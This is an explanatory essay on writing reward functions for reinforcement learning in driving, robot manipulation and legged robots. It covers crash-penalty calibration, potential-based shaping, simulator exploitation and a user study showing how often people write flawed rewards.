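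Nine of the ten rewards gave enough information for the calculation, and seven of the nine ranked the crash above the parked car. The table shows three of the failures, followed by the two rewards that passed.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving round a roundabout, 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
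| Crossing a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crash in the last row, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the effect of speed on the penalty. The figure here includes it, as their later calculation does.)

Comparing the returns explains the failures. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre, so driving half of a 1 km route earns about 500 points, while the crash subtracts only about 2. The 2020 reward subtracts 50 points for a collision, but a car that stays still loses thousands for not moving at the desired speed.

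Knox and colleagues had to assume some of the speeds and route lengths, but the gaps are too large for those assumptions to explain the results. One of the seven failed rewards is excusable because its designers wrote it for a racing video game. Six of the eight rewards for ordinary driving failed.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Passing this test shows only that a certain crash is worse than staying parked. Real driving always carries some risk, so a designer also needs to know how much risk the reward allows. Let A be the crash, B the parked car and C the successful trip, and suppose that a car which sets off succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes. The indifference point is the value of p at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

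G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Here G is the return of each run. The reward favours driving if the chance of success is above this value, and staying parked if it is below.

If completing a 10 km route is worth 10, a crash is worth −100 and staying parked is worth 0, then driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10p − 100(1 − p) = 0, where p is the probability of completing the route. This gives p = 100/110, or about 0.91, which is ten successful trips for every crash. Assuming each crash happens halfway along the route, the car drives (10 + 0.5) × 10 = 105 km per crash. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once per 105 km. Even with a crash penalty ten times the size of the success reward, a car that drives 500 km a month could crash several times a month and still score higher than a parked one.

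Requiring a million km per crash would take a penalty of −999,995, because p/(1 − p) would have to be 99,999.5. The crash rate that the rewards allow also depends on the length of the route. If the route were 1 km long and the other rewards stayed the same, the original penalty of −100 would allow a crash every 10.5 km.

Knox and colleagues applied this calculation to the two rewards that had passed the first test. The acceptable crash rate was one per 0.11 km under the junction reward and one per 1.02 km under the crowd reward. The researchers compared these figures with crash rates for drivers in the United States, including a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17, made by multiplying the sober rate for that age by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of the drunk teenagers. Even the crowd reward, the strictest, allowed 2,000 times their crash rate.

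This implies that the drunk teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km per crash and the sober ones about 75,000 km. In the 10 km example, the crash penalty would need to be about −2,000 to match the drunk teenagers and −75,000 to match the sober ones. The comparison is inexact because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count every touch. But minor scrapes are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

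Mild penalties have remained common. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or driving off the road. If these were the only rewards and staying parked earned 0, the car would earn more on average by setting off whenever its chance of arriving was above 37.5 percent, even if every failure meant hitting a pedestrian. The full reward also includes terms for speed and progress, which would lower that threshold. However, the paper is about controlling rare risks, so the reward may not be the system's only safeguard.

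The calculation is simpler when the reward is proportional to distance. Driving and parking score equally when the reward collected between crashes equals the crash penalty, so the accepted distance is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. The Tartu policy receives 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. At the strictest setting, the penalty for a collision at 36 km/h is 2 points, which equals the reward for eight waypoints, or about 400 metres of driving. If the smaller terms are ignored, driving therefore scores higher than parking for any car that averages more than 400 metres between crashes at that speed.

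### Why designers keep the penalties small

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties mild, because a car may otherwise learn not to move. Untrained policies crash often. With a penalty of −1,000,000, a policy that crashes on half its trips averages about −500,000 per trip, compared with 0 for staying parked. The car may then stop driving before it has had enough practice to become safe. *DriveMind* (2025) describes one reward with a large collision penalty that produced comfortable but often over-cautious driving, and another that consisted only of a collision penalty, for which staying still was often the best strategy. A smaller penalty would not have fixed the second reward, because nothing in it rewarded driving.

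Knox and colleagues accept that heavy penalties can stop a car from learning, but they argue that designers should solve this by changing the training method, not the definition of good driving. Under a strict reward, not driving is the correct choice for a car that still drives badly. A penalty mild enough to get that car moving will also be too mild once it drives well. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or adding temporary rewards to help learning. For example, the collision penalty could start small and rise to its true value as the car improves. They did not test this approach, and they leave showing that it works to future research.

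CaRL, which Jaeger and colleagues trained on route completion, is a good test of this disagreement. A full route is worth 100 points, and a collision ends the run and deducts 1 point. They kept this extra penalty small to avoid discouraging the agent from starting to drive. Crashing halfway therefore earns about 49 points and staying parked earns 0, so the reward fails the preference test. But the trained agent was much safer than the other reinforcement learning systems in the comparison. Its rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36, against 2.42 for Roach, and its rate with pedestrians was 0.01, against 0.45.

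The reward worked because a car that crashes also loses the reward for the rest of the route. Finishing without a crash therefore has the highest return, and training pushes the agent towards it. The reward wrongly ranks even a trip that is certain to end in a crash above staying parked, but this would matter only when the car could not finish the route safely, for instance in thick fog or with failing brakes. The benchmark could not reveal the problem because its score has the same fault. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for infractions, so a parked car scores 0 and a car that crashes halfway scores more.

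The preference test is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will do in a simulator where it is expected to finish every route. It is more informative about a car on real roads, where refusing to drive is sometimes right.

### A procedure for going from objectives to weights

The checks find faults in an existing reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure for writing a reward, intended for non-experts in reinforcement learning. The procedure goes from stated objectives to reward terms and then to weights.

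The designer starts by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, while "drive safely" and "drive smoothly" reduce collisions and discomfort. The designer then chooses a measure for each underlying objective, such as minutes for time, dollars for cost and a passenger's rating for discomfort. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk. Measurement remains a problem under this procedure, because an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian also produces a high peak, and a heavy car that hits one may barely slow down.

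The next step removes overlap between terms. The designer draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and assigns each variable a measurement cost. A variable needs no term of its own if the chosen terms already account for all its causes. For example, if repair bills depend only on collision damage and wear, a designer who measures both can leave out the bills. An algorithm then looks for the set of terms with the lowest total measurement cost that accounts for everything the designer wants to include. Shi and Knox prove that it finds this set and that the computation stays manageable as the diagram grows.

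This rule avoids double counting as long as the designer knows the causes, but it also lets the designer replace collisions with their causes, such as speed and following distance. The reward would then describe how to drive instead of what should result, which Knox and colleagues had warned against in their review.

A person sets the weights by choosing between pairs of imaginary trips. Suppose the reward has two terms, minutes and hard stops. If the person would accept a trip 10 minutes longer to avoid two hard stops, each stop must count for more than 5 minutes. If they would refuse a trip 20 minutes longer, each stop must count for less than 10. The next question would be about a trip 15 minutes longer. Each answer removes about half of the remaining possibilities, so the number of questions grows slowly with the precision the designer wants. This matters for collisions, whose weight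 may need to be a million times larger than another term's.

The method assumes that people want a weighted sum and answer without mistakes. Each question concerns a choice that earlier answers left open, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also prevents the procedure from detecting a wrong answer, and a wrong answer could permanently exclude the right weights. Mistakes seem most likely with rare crashes, where the person might have to choose between one crash per 100,000 trips and one crash per 200,000 trips with each trip taking three minutes longer.

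Nobody has yet shown that the procedure produces a good reward. Shi and Knox give algorithms and proofs, with driving as an illustration, but they did not train a policy, run an experiment on any task or try the procedure with users.

The closest method with test results is the one by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which also chooses terms first and then fits weights to choices between imaginary runs. In one set of tests, a language model made the choices after reading a realistic description of the goals. They measured how closely the resulting reward's ranking of simulated runs matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. For highway driving, agreement was 0.95 when the true reward counted only speed. When the true reward balanced speed against safe distances, agreement was −0.03, worse than the 0.27 they got by asking a language model to write the reward. A far more detailed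 description raised the method's agreement only to 0.20. The method did much better on one version of the insulin task, with 0.85 against 0.27. In all their tests, a formula or a language model made the choices, so we don't yet know whether people can choose sensibly between imaginary runs, some of which could never happen.

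## Adding intermediate rewards so that a robot can learn

A robot can fail to learn from a reward function that ranks every outcome correctly. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The obvious reward is 1 when one brick sits on the other and 0 otherwise. This reward is close to the true objective and needs no weights, but it is sparse, meaning that the agent seldom receives anything but 0. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, and random movements of six arm joints and three fingers almost never stack a brick. Every attempt scores 0, so the scores give no basis for favouring one attempt over another. The arm made no progress with this reward.

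Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, say that finding a non-zero reward becomes exponentially harder as a task takes more steps or the robot can move in more ways. If an untrained robot completes each stage of a three-stage task by accident once in 100 tries, it would complete all three about once in a million attempts. Even then, the reward doesn't show which movements mattered. Riachi and colleagues point out that giving rewards only at the end worsens this problem, known as credit assignment, and increases the amount of data an agent needs. A simulator can run a million attempts, but a real arm would wear out, and someone would have to put the bricks back after each attempt.

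Designers therefore add smaller rewards for steps such as moving the hand closer to the brick, touching it or lifting it. This is called reward shaping. It turns a sparse reward into a dense one, which gives the agent feedback at most steps. But each added reward is a new proxy, and the agent may find a way to collect it without finishing the task.

### Why the bicycle went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

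*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which the robot loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. The table compares this naive bonus with one that also subtracts 3 points for every step away. Neither case uses discounting.

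| | No bonus | Naive bonus | Bonus that cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the goal | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Total for the loop | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the naive bonus, the agent gains a point every time it goes forward and back, so it always scores higher by putting off the goal. In the last column, the bonuses for the loop add up to zero, and the agent loses 2 points, as it would with no bonus. It still gets +2 for each step in the right direction.

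Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a long run, the added terms come to

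[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the starting state's appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The agent cannot change where it started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

The γ in the formula stops the agent from gaining reward by going back and forth between states. If two neighbouring states have potentials of 0 and 3, and γ is 0.9, going forward adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Going back subtracts 3, but one step later, so the loss is discounted to 2.7 and the loop adds nothing. If the designer left γ out of the formula and used the plain difference in potentials, going forward would add 3 and going back would still subtract only 2.7, so the agent would gain 0.3 points per loop. When an attempt ends, no later step cancels the potential of the last state. Setting the potential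 to zero wherever an attempt can end solves this.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that does not have this form may change which policy is best. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to such rewards.

However, the guarantee only preserves the best policy under the original reward, so if that reward is wrong, the shaped one is wrong in the same way. It also doesn't ensure fast learning, which depends on the choice of potential. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the return that the best policy would earn from it, but a designer who knew that return would have little need for training. A rough estimate, such as the distance to the goal, can still help. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent shaped in this way learns exactly as if it had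 started with the potentials as its first estimates of future return. The potentials therefore act as a first guess that experience can correct, unlike a naive bonus, which stays in the objective permanently.

### The arm that would not stack its brick

For the Lego task, Popov and colleagues based the arm's reward at each step on how far it had got, without using potentials.

| Stage | Reward per step |
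|---|---|
| Fingers moving towards the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as they get closer |
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick moving towards the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it gets closer |
| First brick stacked on the second | 1 |

They arrived at this list by trying simpler ones. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it learned to stack the bricks only with the full list.

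The designers also ran into three failures while working out the reward terms. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The grasping reward depended on the height of a point on the brick, and the designers had chosen the wrong point, so flipping the brick presumably raised that point enough to count as a lift. In another, the arm picked up the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, because neither the reaching reward nor the grasping reward depended on whether the arm could then stack the brick. In the third, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward.

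The third failure looks like that of the delivery robot that never delivers its parcel, but the cause may be different. An attempt lasts 150 steps, so with the values in the table, an arm that held the brick throughout could earn at most 37.5 points from the grasping reward. Arms that stacked reliably earned more than 100. If the values were similar when the failure occurred, stacking earned more than holding, as intended, and the arm was stuck because every small change from holding towards stacking lowered its score at first. The rewards in the final list rise all the way from reaching to stacking, which leaves fewer points where an arm can get stuck this way.

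Potential-based shaping would have removed the repeated reward for holding the brick. With a potential of 0.25 for a lifted brick and a discount factor of 0.99, lifting it earns about 0.25 once, and each further step of holding it subtracts 0.0025. But letting go would still briefly lower the reward, so the arm would still have to learn by trial and error to let go despite that drop.

In simulation, policies trained with the finished method stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Learning took fewer than 10 million steps, equivalent to less than 10 hours on 16 robots. Popov and colleagues nevertheless warn that a small mistake in shaping the reward for a complex task can make learning fail completely. They add that a real robot may lack the information needed to compute the reward. Their simulator supplied the exact position of each brick, which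 a laboratory could measure only with extra equipment.

### The reward for a sprinting robot

Reward functions for legged robots are longer. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall to run and to corner at speed. A lighter version ran 100 metres in 14 seconds, averaging 7.14 metres per second. They published all 21 terms of the hand-written reward, which the table groups by purpose.

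| Purpose | Terms and weights |
|---|---|
| Following commands | Matching the commanded velocity, 5; moving in the commanded direction, 3; forward speed, 2 |
| Staying upright and steady | Torso orientation, 1; angular momentum, 1; body height, 1; rolling and pitching, −0.05 |
| Placing the feet | Feet too close together, −5; sliding, −0.2; excessive contact force, −0.01 |
| Keeping a normal posture | Hip deviation, −2; arm and waist deviation when standing, −0.2; shoulder deviation, −0.1; contact with anything except the feet, −1 |
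| Sparing the joints and motors | Joint position limits, −5; joint speed limits, −5; change in action, −0.1; torque limits, −0.01; hip torque limits, −0.01; motor power squared, −0.005; joint acceleration, −0.00000025 |

These terms make up 80 percent of the reward mix. The other 20 percent is a style reward from neural networks that compare the robot's movement with recordings of people standing, turning, walking and running.

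The weights can't be compared directly to judge importance, because the terms have different units. The weight on joint acceleration is small, but the term squares the acceleration, so a joint that accelerates at 1,000 radians per second squared reduces the reward by 0.25 points at that step.

Few of these terms are shaping in the strict sense. The designers penalize jerky movement because they want the finished robot to move smoothly, not as a temporary hint. The terms in the last row of the table mostly protect the machine. Joints that hit their limits can break, and sudden changes of command strain the motors and gears. The energy term keeps the power each joint needs within what its motor can deliver.

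Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, are more explicit about this purpose. Their reward for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged walking robot, has 19 terms. They added penalties for reaching joint limits "for safety" and a penalty on foot force to soften each step and lower the risk of damage. They gave the joint-limit penalty a weight of −100 because earlier policies had still touched a limit for a single step. Matching the commanded speed perfectly earns 5 points per step, so one joint at its limit for one step cancels 20 steps of perfect tracking.

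All these terms are proxies for safety, since none of them measures damage or injury. If the humanoid's body hit a person, this would count only as contact by a part other than the feet, which has a weight of −1, compared with 5 for keeping to the commanded velocity. Whoever gives the commands has to keep the robot clear of people. A policy can also incur these penalties when doing so earns more reward elsewhere. The torque penalty begins at 90 percent of the limit, or 80 percent for the hip joints that swing the legs, yet at the highest speed tested on the real robot those hip joints and the knees worked at about 99 percent. The designers wanted speed and may have been content to get it for a small penalty, but Zhao warned about this kind of trade when people encode absolute prohibitions as penalties.

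Similar penalties recur across robots, sometimes with the same weights. *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) both list −0.1 for changes in action and −10 for joint limits. But the first multiplies the −10 by how far each joint goes past its limit, while the second multiplies it by the number of joints past their limits. A robot with one joint 0.05 radians over would lose 0.5 points under the first reward and 10 under the second, before both are scaled by the time step. The shared −10 may come more from convention than from any measurement of what damages a joint.

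A long list of reward terms may not be necessary. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, say that rewards for humanoids have often had more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune and training brittle. They used fewer than 10 kinds of term. They rewarded their robots for following commands, lifting their feet to the right height and not falling, and penalized extreme poses, badly placed feet, a tilted torso and jerky actions. Two different humanoids learned to walk over rough ground with nearly the same reward. To make training more stable, they also restricted the joint positions that the policy could request, based on each joint's limits. Restricting actions is also another way to enforce a limit, since the policy cannot choose an unavailable action to gain more reward elsewhere.

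Seo and colleagues increased the penalties gradually as the robots learned to stay up for longer, which they found made learning considerably simpler. Knox and colleagues had proposed, but not tested, the same approach for crash penalties in driving. The humanoid result is encouraging, although a penalty for jerky movement is much milder than one large enough to make crashes acceptably rare.

### What went wrong before the robot could sprint

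The work on the sprinting robot also shows how much a designer may have to learn about a machine before writing its reward. The usual way to teach turning is to reward the robot for matching a commanded rate of rotation at every moment. This works at walking speed, but when the robot sprints, its torso has to twist left and right with each stride, and the reward penalises that twisting as an error. In a simulated test, a robot trained this way was commanded to turn with a radius of 18.6 metres and ran in a circle with a radius of 146.7 metres. Huang and colleagues replaced this reward term at higher speeds with one based on the direction of travel, which changes more slowly than the twisting. The radius fell to 24.2 metres, and the robot learned to lean into the bend.

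The style reward caused a different failure. Because it could be negative, the policy learned to end its attempts early to limit its losses. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points per step on average and the discount factor is 0.99. A robot that stays up for the full 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, loses about 10 points, whereas one that falls after 10 steps loses about 1. Huang and colleagues changed the formula so that the style reward could never fall below zero. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy whenever the agent can affect how long an attempt lasts.

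Using one network to score the style of all four skills caused another problem. The network checked whether a movement resembled any of the recordings, so a robot that stood still when commanded to turn on the spot still scored well for style. The robot turned at 0.08 radians per second instead of 0.6. Turning correctly would have earned only about 0.03 points more per step than not turning, which was too little for the robot to learn the footwork. With a separate network for each skill, the difference rose to between 0.10 and 0.12 points, and the robot turned at 0.59 radians per second. Even when the correct behavior earns the most under a dense reward, the robot may therefore not learn it, as with the sparse reward in the Lego task.

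### When the fault is in the simulator

In simulation, thousands of copies of a robot can fall over without damaging any hardware. But a simulator only approximates physics, and according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a policy can perform very well simply by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. The same movements may fail on the real robot.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators made of neural networks that learned to predict the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from 10,000 recorded moments of walking. The recordings included no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 attempts inside the simulators, but in all 80 attempts outside them. In simulation, the policies had moved into situations far from any in the recordings,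 where the simulator's prediction errors favoured them.

This result came from an error in the simulator, which failed to predict the falls. The reward was not at fault, because falling was as bad as the designers believed. A policy that exploits a simulator's errors stops earning reward on the real machine, while one that exploits a wrong reward continues to earn it. The two problems also need different fixes, since more accurate physics would have helped ANYmal D but would not have stopped the bicycle from circling.

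Both faults can occur together. In *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a two-armed robot had to place a can beside a pot, and a program checked their final positions. Sometimes the policy used the wrong arm and hit the pot on the way. In simulation, the blow could push the pot unrealistically far, to a position that passed the check. On the real robot, the same blow moved the pot much less, so the attempt often failed. The simulator exaggerated the push, but the reward was also the same for a shove as for a careful placement, so a harder shove might still have earned full reward with accurate physics.

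A drop in performance on real hardware doesn't prove that a policy has exploited anything. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy tested on a small robot arm succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. Simulators can also make a policy look worse than it is. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a can that a robot had placed correctly in simulation. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one simulation step, while the robot wasn't touching it, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the policy.

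Designers guard against these errors by varying the simulator, so that a policy cannot rely on one version of the physics. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz varied friction, mass and starting position, and pushed the simulated robot every 10 to 15 seconds. They also trained a network on recordings from the real motors to predict the torque each would produce. Before they added this network, they had serious difficulty moving policies to the real robot. Penalties for jerky or forceful movement probably help too, since simulated motors may follow commands that real ones cannot. A reward term may therefore be there to make up for a weakness in the simulator, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell what the designers wanted.

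### Learning without intermediate rewards

Some methods keep the sparse reward and make success easier to find. Popov and colleagues started some attempts partway through the task. When they started with the brick already in the hand, the arm still could not learn from the sparse reward alone. They then started attempts at random points along the successful runs of an arm that could already stack, and the arm learned the whole task from the sparse reward in about 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. Learning with the shaped reward from ordinary starting positions had taken ten times as much experience.

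The drawback is that something must already be able to do the task. Popov and colleagues used a previously trained controller and suggest that a human demonstrator could replace it. On a real robot, the demonstrator would have to do the first part of each attempt before the agent took over.

Nair and colleagues combined demonstrations with a technique called hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts. If the arm was meant to put a block at point A but left it at point B, the attempt earns no reward for A, but the learning algorithm also stores it as a successful attempt to put the block at B. After many such failures, the arm has learned to put blocks in many places, possibly including A. On simulated tasks that included stacking blocks, the combined method learned about ten times faster than earlier reinforcement learning methods.

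Relabelling suits tasks in which the goal is a position and a failed attempt at one goal counts as a success at a similar one. It helps less if the arm never touches the block, because each relabelled attempt shows only how to leave the block where it was. It is also hard to apply to a goal such as running without damaging the motors, since a run that damages them is not a useful example of achieving some other goal.

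Demonstrations are also limited, because people cannot demonstrate everything a robot might do. Huang and colleagues found that at still higher speeds their humanoid's gait departed from the human recordings, as it held its body lower and exaggerated its arm swings. They had no suitable recordings to guide its gait at those speeds.

A sparse reward can still be hacked if the test for success is flawed. The robot that shoved the pot passed such a test. *Prism-GRPO* compared three training methods on that task and found that the robot occasionally cheated when trained only on the pass-or-fail result. It did not cheat at all when the training also favoured cleaner attempts among those with the same result, and its rate of genuine success was comparable. In that case, the extra information about how the robot did the task made the reward a better measure of the intended behaviour.

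## What people do when asked to write a reward function

The team behind the Lego arm found its reward terms by trial and error. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, breaks this method into four steps. The designer writes a candidate reward, picks a learning algorithm, trains a policy and, if the policy isn't right, changes the reward and repeats the process.

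Most designers write reward functions by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, half of whom had most recently written a reward for a robotics task. Of the 24, 22 (92 percent) had used trial and error, as had all the driving researchers who described their methods to Knox and colleagues. Seven of the survey respondents had changed a reward because the agent found a loophole, and 13 because the agent stopped improving before it was good enough. Designers therefore use the same process both to correct which behavior is rewarded and to help the agent learn. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) still calls the practice "laborious and error-prone even for expert designers".

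### A game with a known right answer

Booth and colleagues studied the effects of trial and error using a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

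A reward function for this game is a list of four numbers, one for each state of the agent's body: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Unlike most real tasks, the game has a short reward function that is certain to be correct. The list [0, 0, 1, 1] expresses the true objective exactly, because it gives a point for every step without hunger.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

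A designer who tests every candidate reward with the same algorithm may end up with a reward that works well only with that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but predicts new data badly. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm, ranked the rewards again, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

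The rankings were barely correlated. Tau was 0.11 when the researchers changed the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, and between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor. For example, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] led to about 47 steps without hunger in each 200-step run with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 with a discount factor of 0.99.

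These figures probably overstate the problem. The discount factor is part of the return, so changing it can change which policy is best as well as how easily the agent finds it. Many of the 5,196 rewards may also have been wrong for the task, since the researchers removed only those that were trivially wrong.

In a second experiment, Booth and colleagues trained four standard algorithms on each of 107 hand-written rewards that led to the right behaviour at least when the food and water were close together. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13, and for the sixth it was 0.25. In the most extreme case, agents using one algorithm spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 runs, while agents using another algorithm with the same reward averaged 107 steps. Thirty more trials narrowed the gap to roughly 139,000 steps against 15,000.

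Overfitting a reward to one algorithm can make comparisons between algorithms unfair. If researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and then test another algorithm on it, the second may do badly only because nobody tuned the reward for it. Zhao gives related advice for medicine: treat a policy's sensitivity to the reward definition as a main result. Zhao argues that if small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the specification has a problem, and researchers cannot simply pick the policy that scored best.

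### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to train the best agent they could in an hour. The participants chose the four reward numbers, the algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud as they worked. The researchers call them experts, although anyone who had taken a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth could qualify. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. All the participants had the rules in writing, could watch their agents play, and would earn a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten.

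The researchers tested each submitted reward by calculating its best policy and comparing that policy's performance with the best possible under [0, 0, 1, 1], for every placement of the food and water. In the easier placements, with the two in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 passed. The other 16 participants, or 53 percent, wrote rewards that failed to encode the task.

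Participants failed more often when the game was harder. The first 12 used a six-by-six grid, and eight of them failed. The researchers saw them struggling and switched to a four-by-four grid for the next 18, eight of whom failed. Some of the failures may also be due to a poor discount factor, because the check used each participant's own choice. But real designers choose discount factors too, and their tasks usually have more than four numbers to set.

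Nearly all participants (97 percent) added intermediate rewards, for example for not being thirsty. They did not need to, because every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, [0, 0, 1, 1]. In the experiment with 107 handwritten rewards, that reward was the best for two of the four algorithms.

Participants averaged about four rewards each, and many abandoned good ones. Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 people who had tried more than one reward and whose final choice worked at least in the easier placements. Fifteen of them (68 percent) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant P20, for instance, tried a reward that led to 138,092 steps without hunger with one algorithm, then submitted one that led to 1,031.

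The 68 percent is a generous count, however. An earlier reward counted as clearly better if it gained 20,000 steps over 5,000 runs, or only four steps per 200-step run. It also needed to win with just one of the three algorithms, even if the participant had tuned the final reward for something else.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then adjust the second version freely and still judge the agent by the first. Knox makes the same recommendation. He reports that none of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that he and his colleagues studied in depth explicitly separated the two versions.

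### Rating each situation instead of adding up

The recordings of people thinking aloud suggest why so many rewards failed. Most participants (83 percent) at some point rated how good each state was and used the ratings as rewards. Participant P28 gave 1 to the best state, −1 to the worst and −0.25 to being only hungry, saying of the last, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent is in each state.

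Participant P25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, that being both was worst and should get −1, and that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. The resulting reward function was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible.

Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the distance between opposite corners in the smaller grid. The agent walks nine steps to the food while only hungry, at 0.3 per step. It eats for about 10 steps at 1 per step, because thirst returns after 10 steps on average. Then it walks nine steps back while hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step. The average reward for the round trip is

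(9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 + 9 × −1) / 28 = 3.7 / 28 ≈ 0.13 per step

An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.3 per step without ever eating. The table shows the same calculation for the true reward and for participant P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], and also covers the case where the corners are only three steps apart.

| Reward per step | Staying at the water | Round trip, 3 steps apart | Round trip, 9 steps apart |
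|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| P25 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| P23 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The table simplifies the game, mainly by assuming that the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food. The agent has only about a 39 percent chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty, so real trips earn less than the table shows. This difference is enough to change the outcome for P23's reward, which Booth and colleagues found works with adjacent corners but not with opposite ones.

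While working, P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, and that a negative reward for being both hungry and thirsty made it worse, because the agent would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function that failed had both features, so knowing about the problem was apparently not enough without adding up the rewards.

P25's four numbers are quite good as a forecast of how promising each state is. An agent that isn't thirsty is in a better position than one that has just eaten but must now walk to the water. But the learning algorithm makes its own forecast by adding up the rewards that are likely to follow each state. Because P25 put the forecast into the reward, the agent could collect reward at every step without going on to eat. If P25 had instead used the numbers as potentials in Ng and colleagues' formula and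 added the result to the true reward, the best policy would not have changed.

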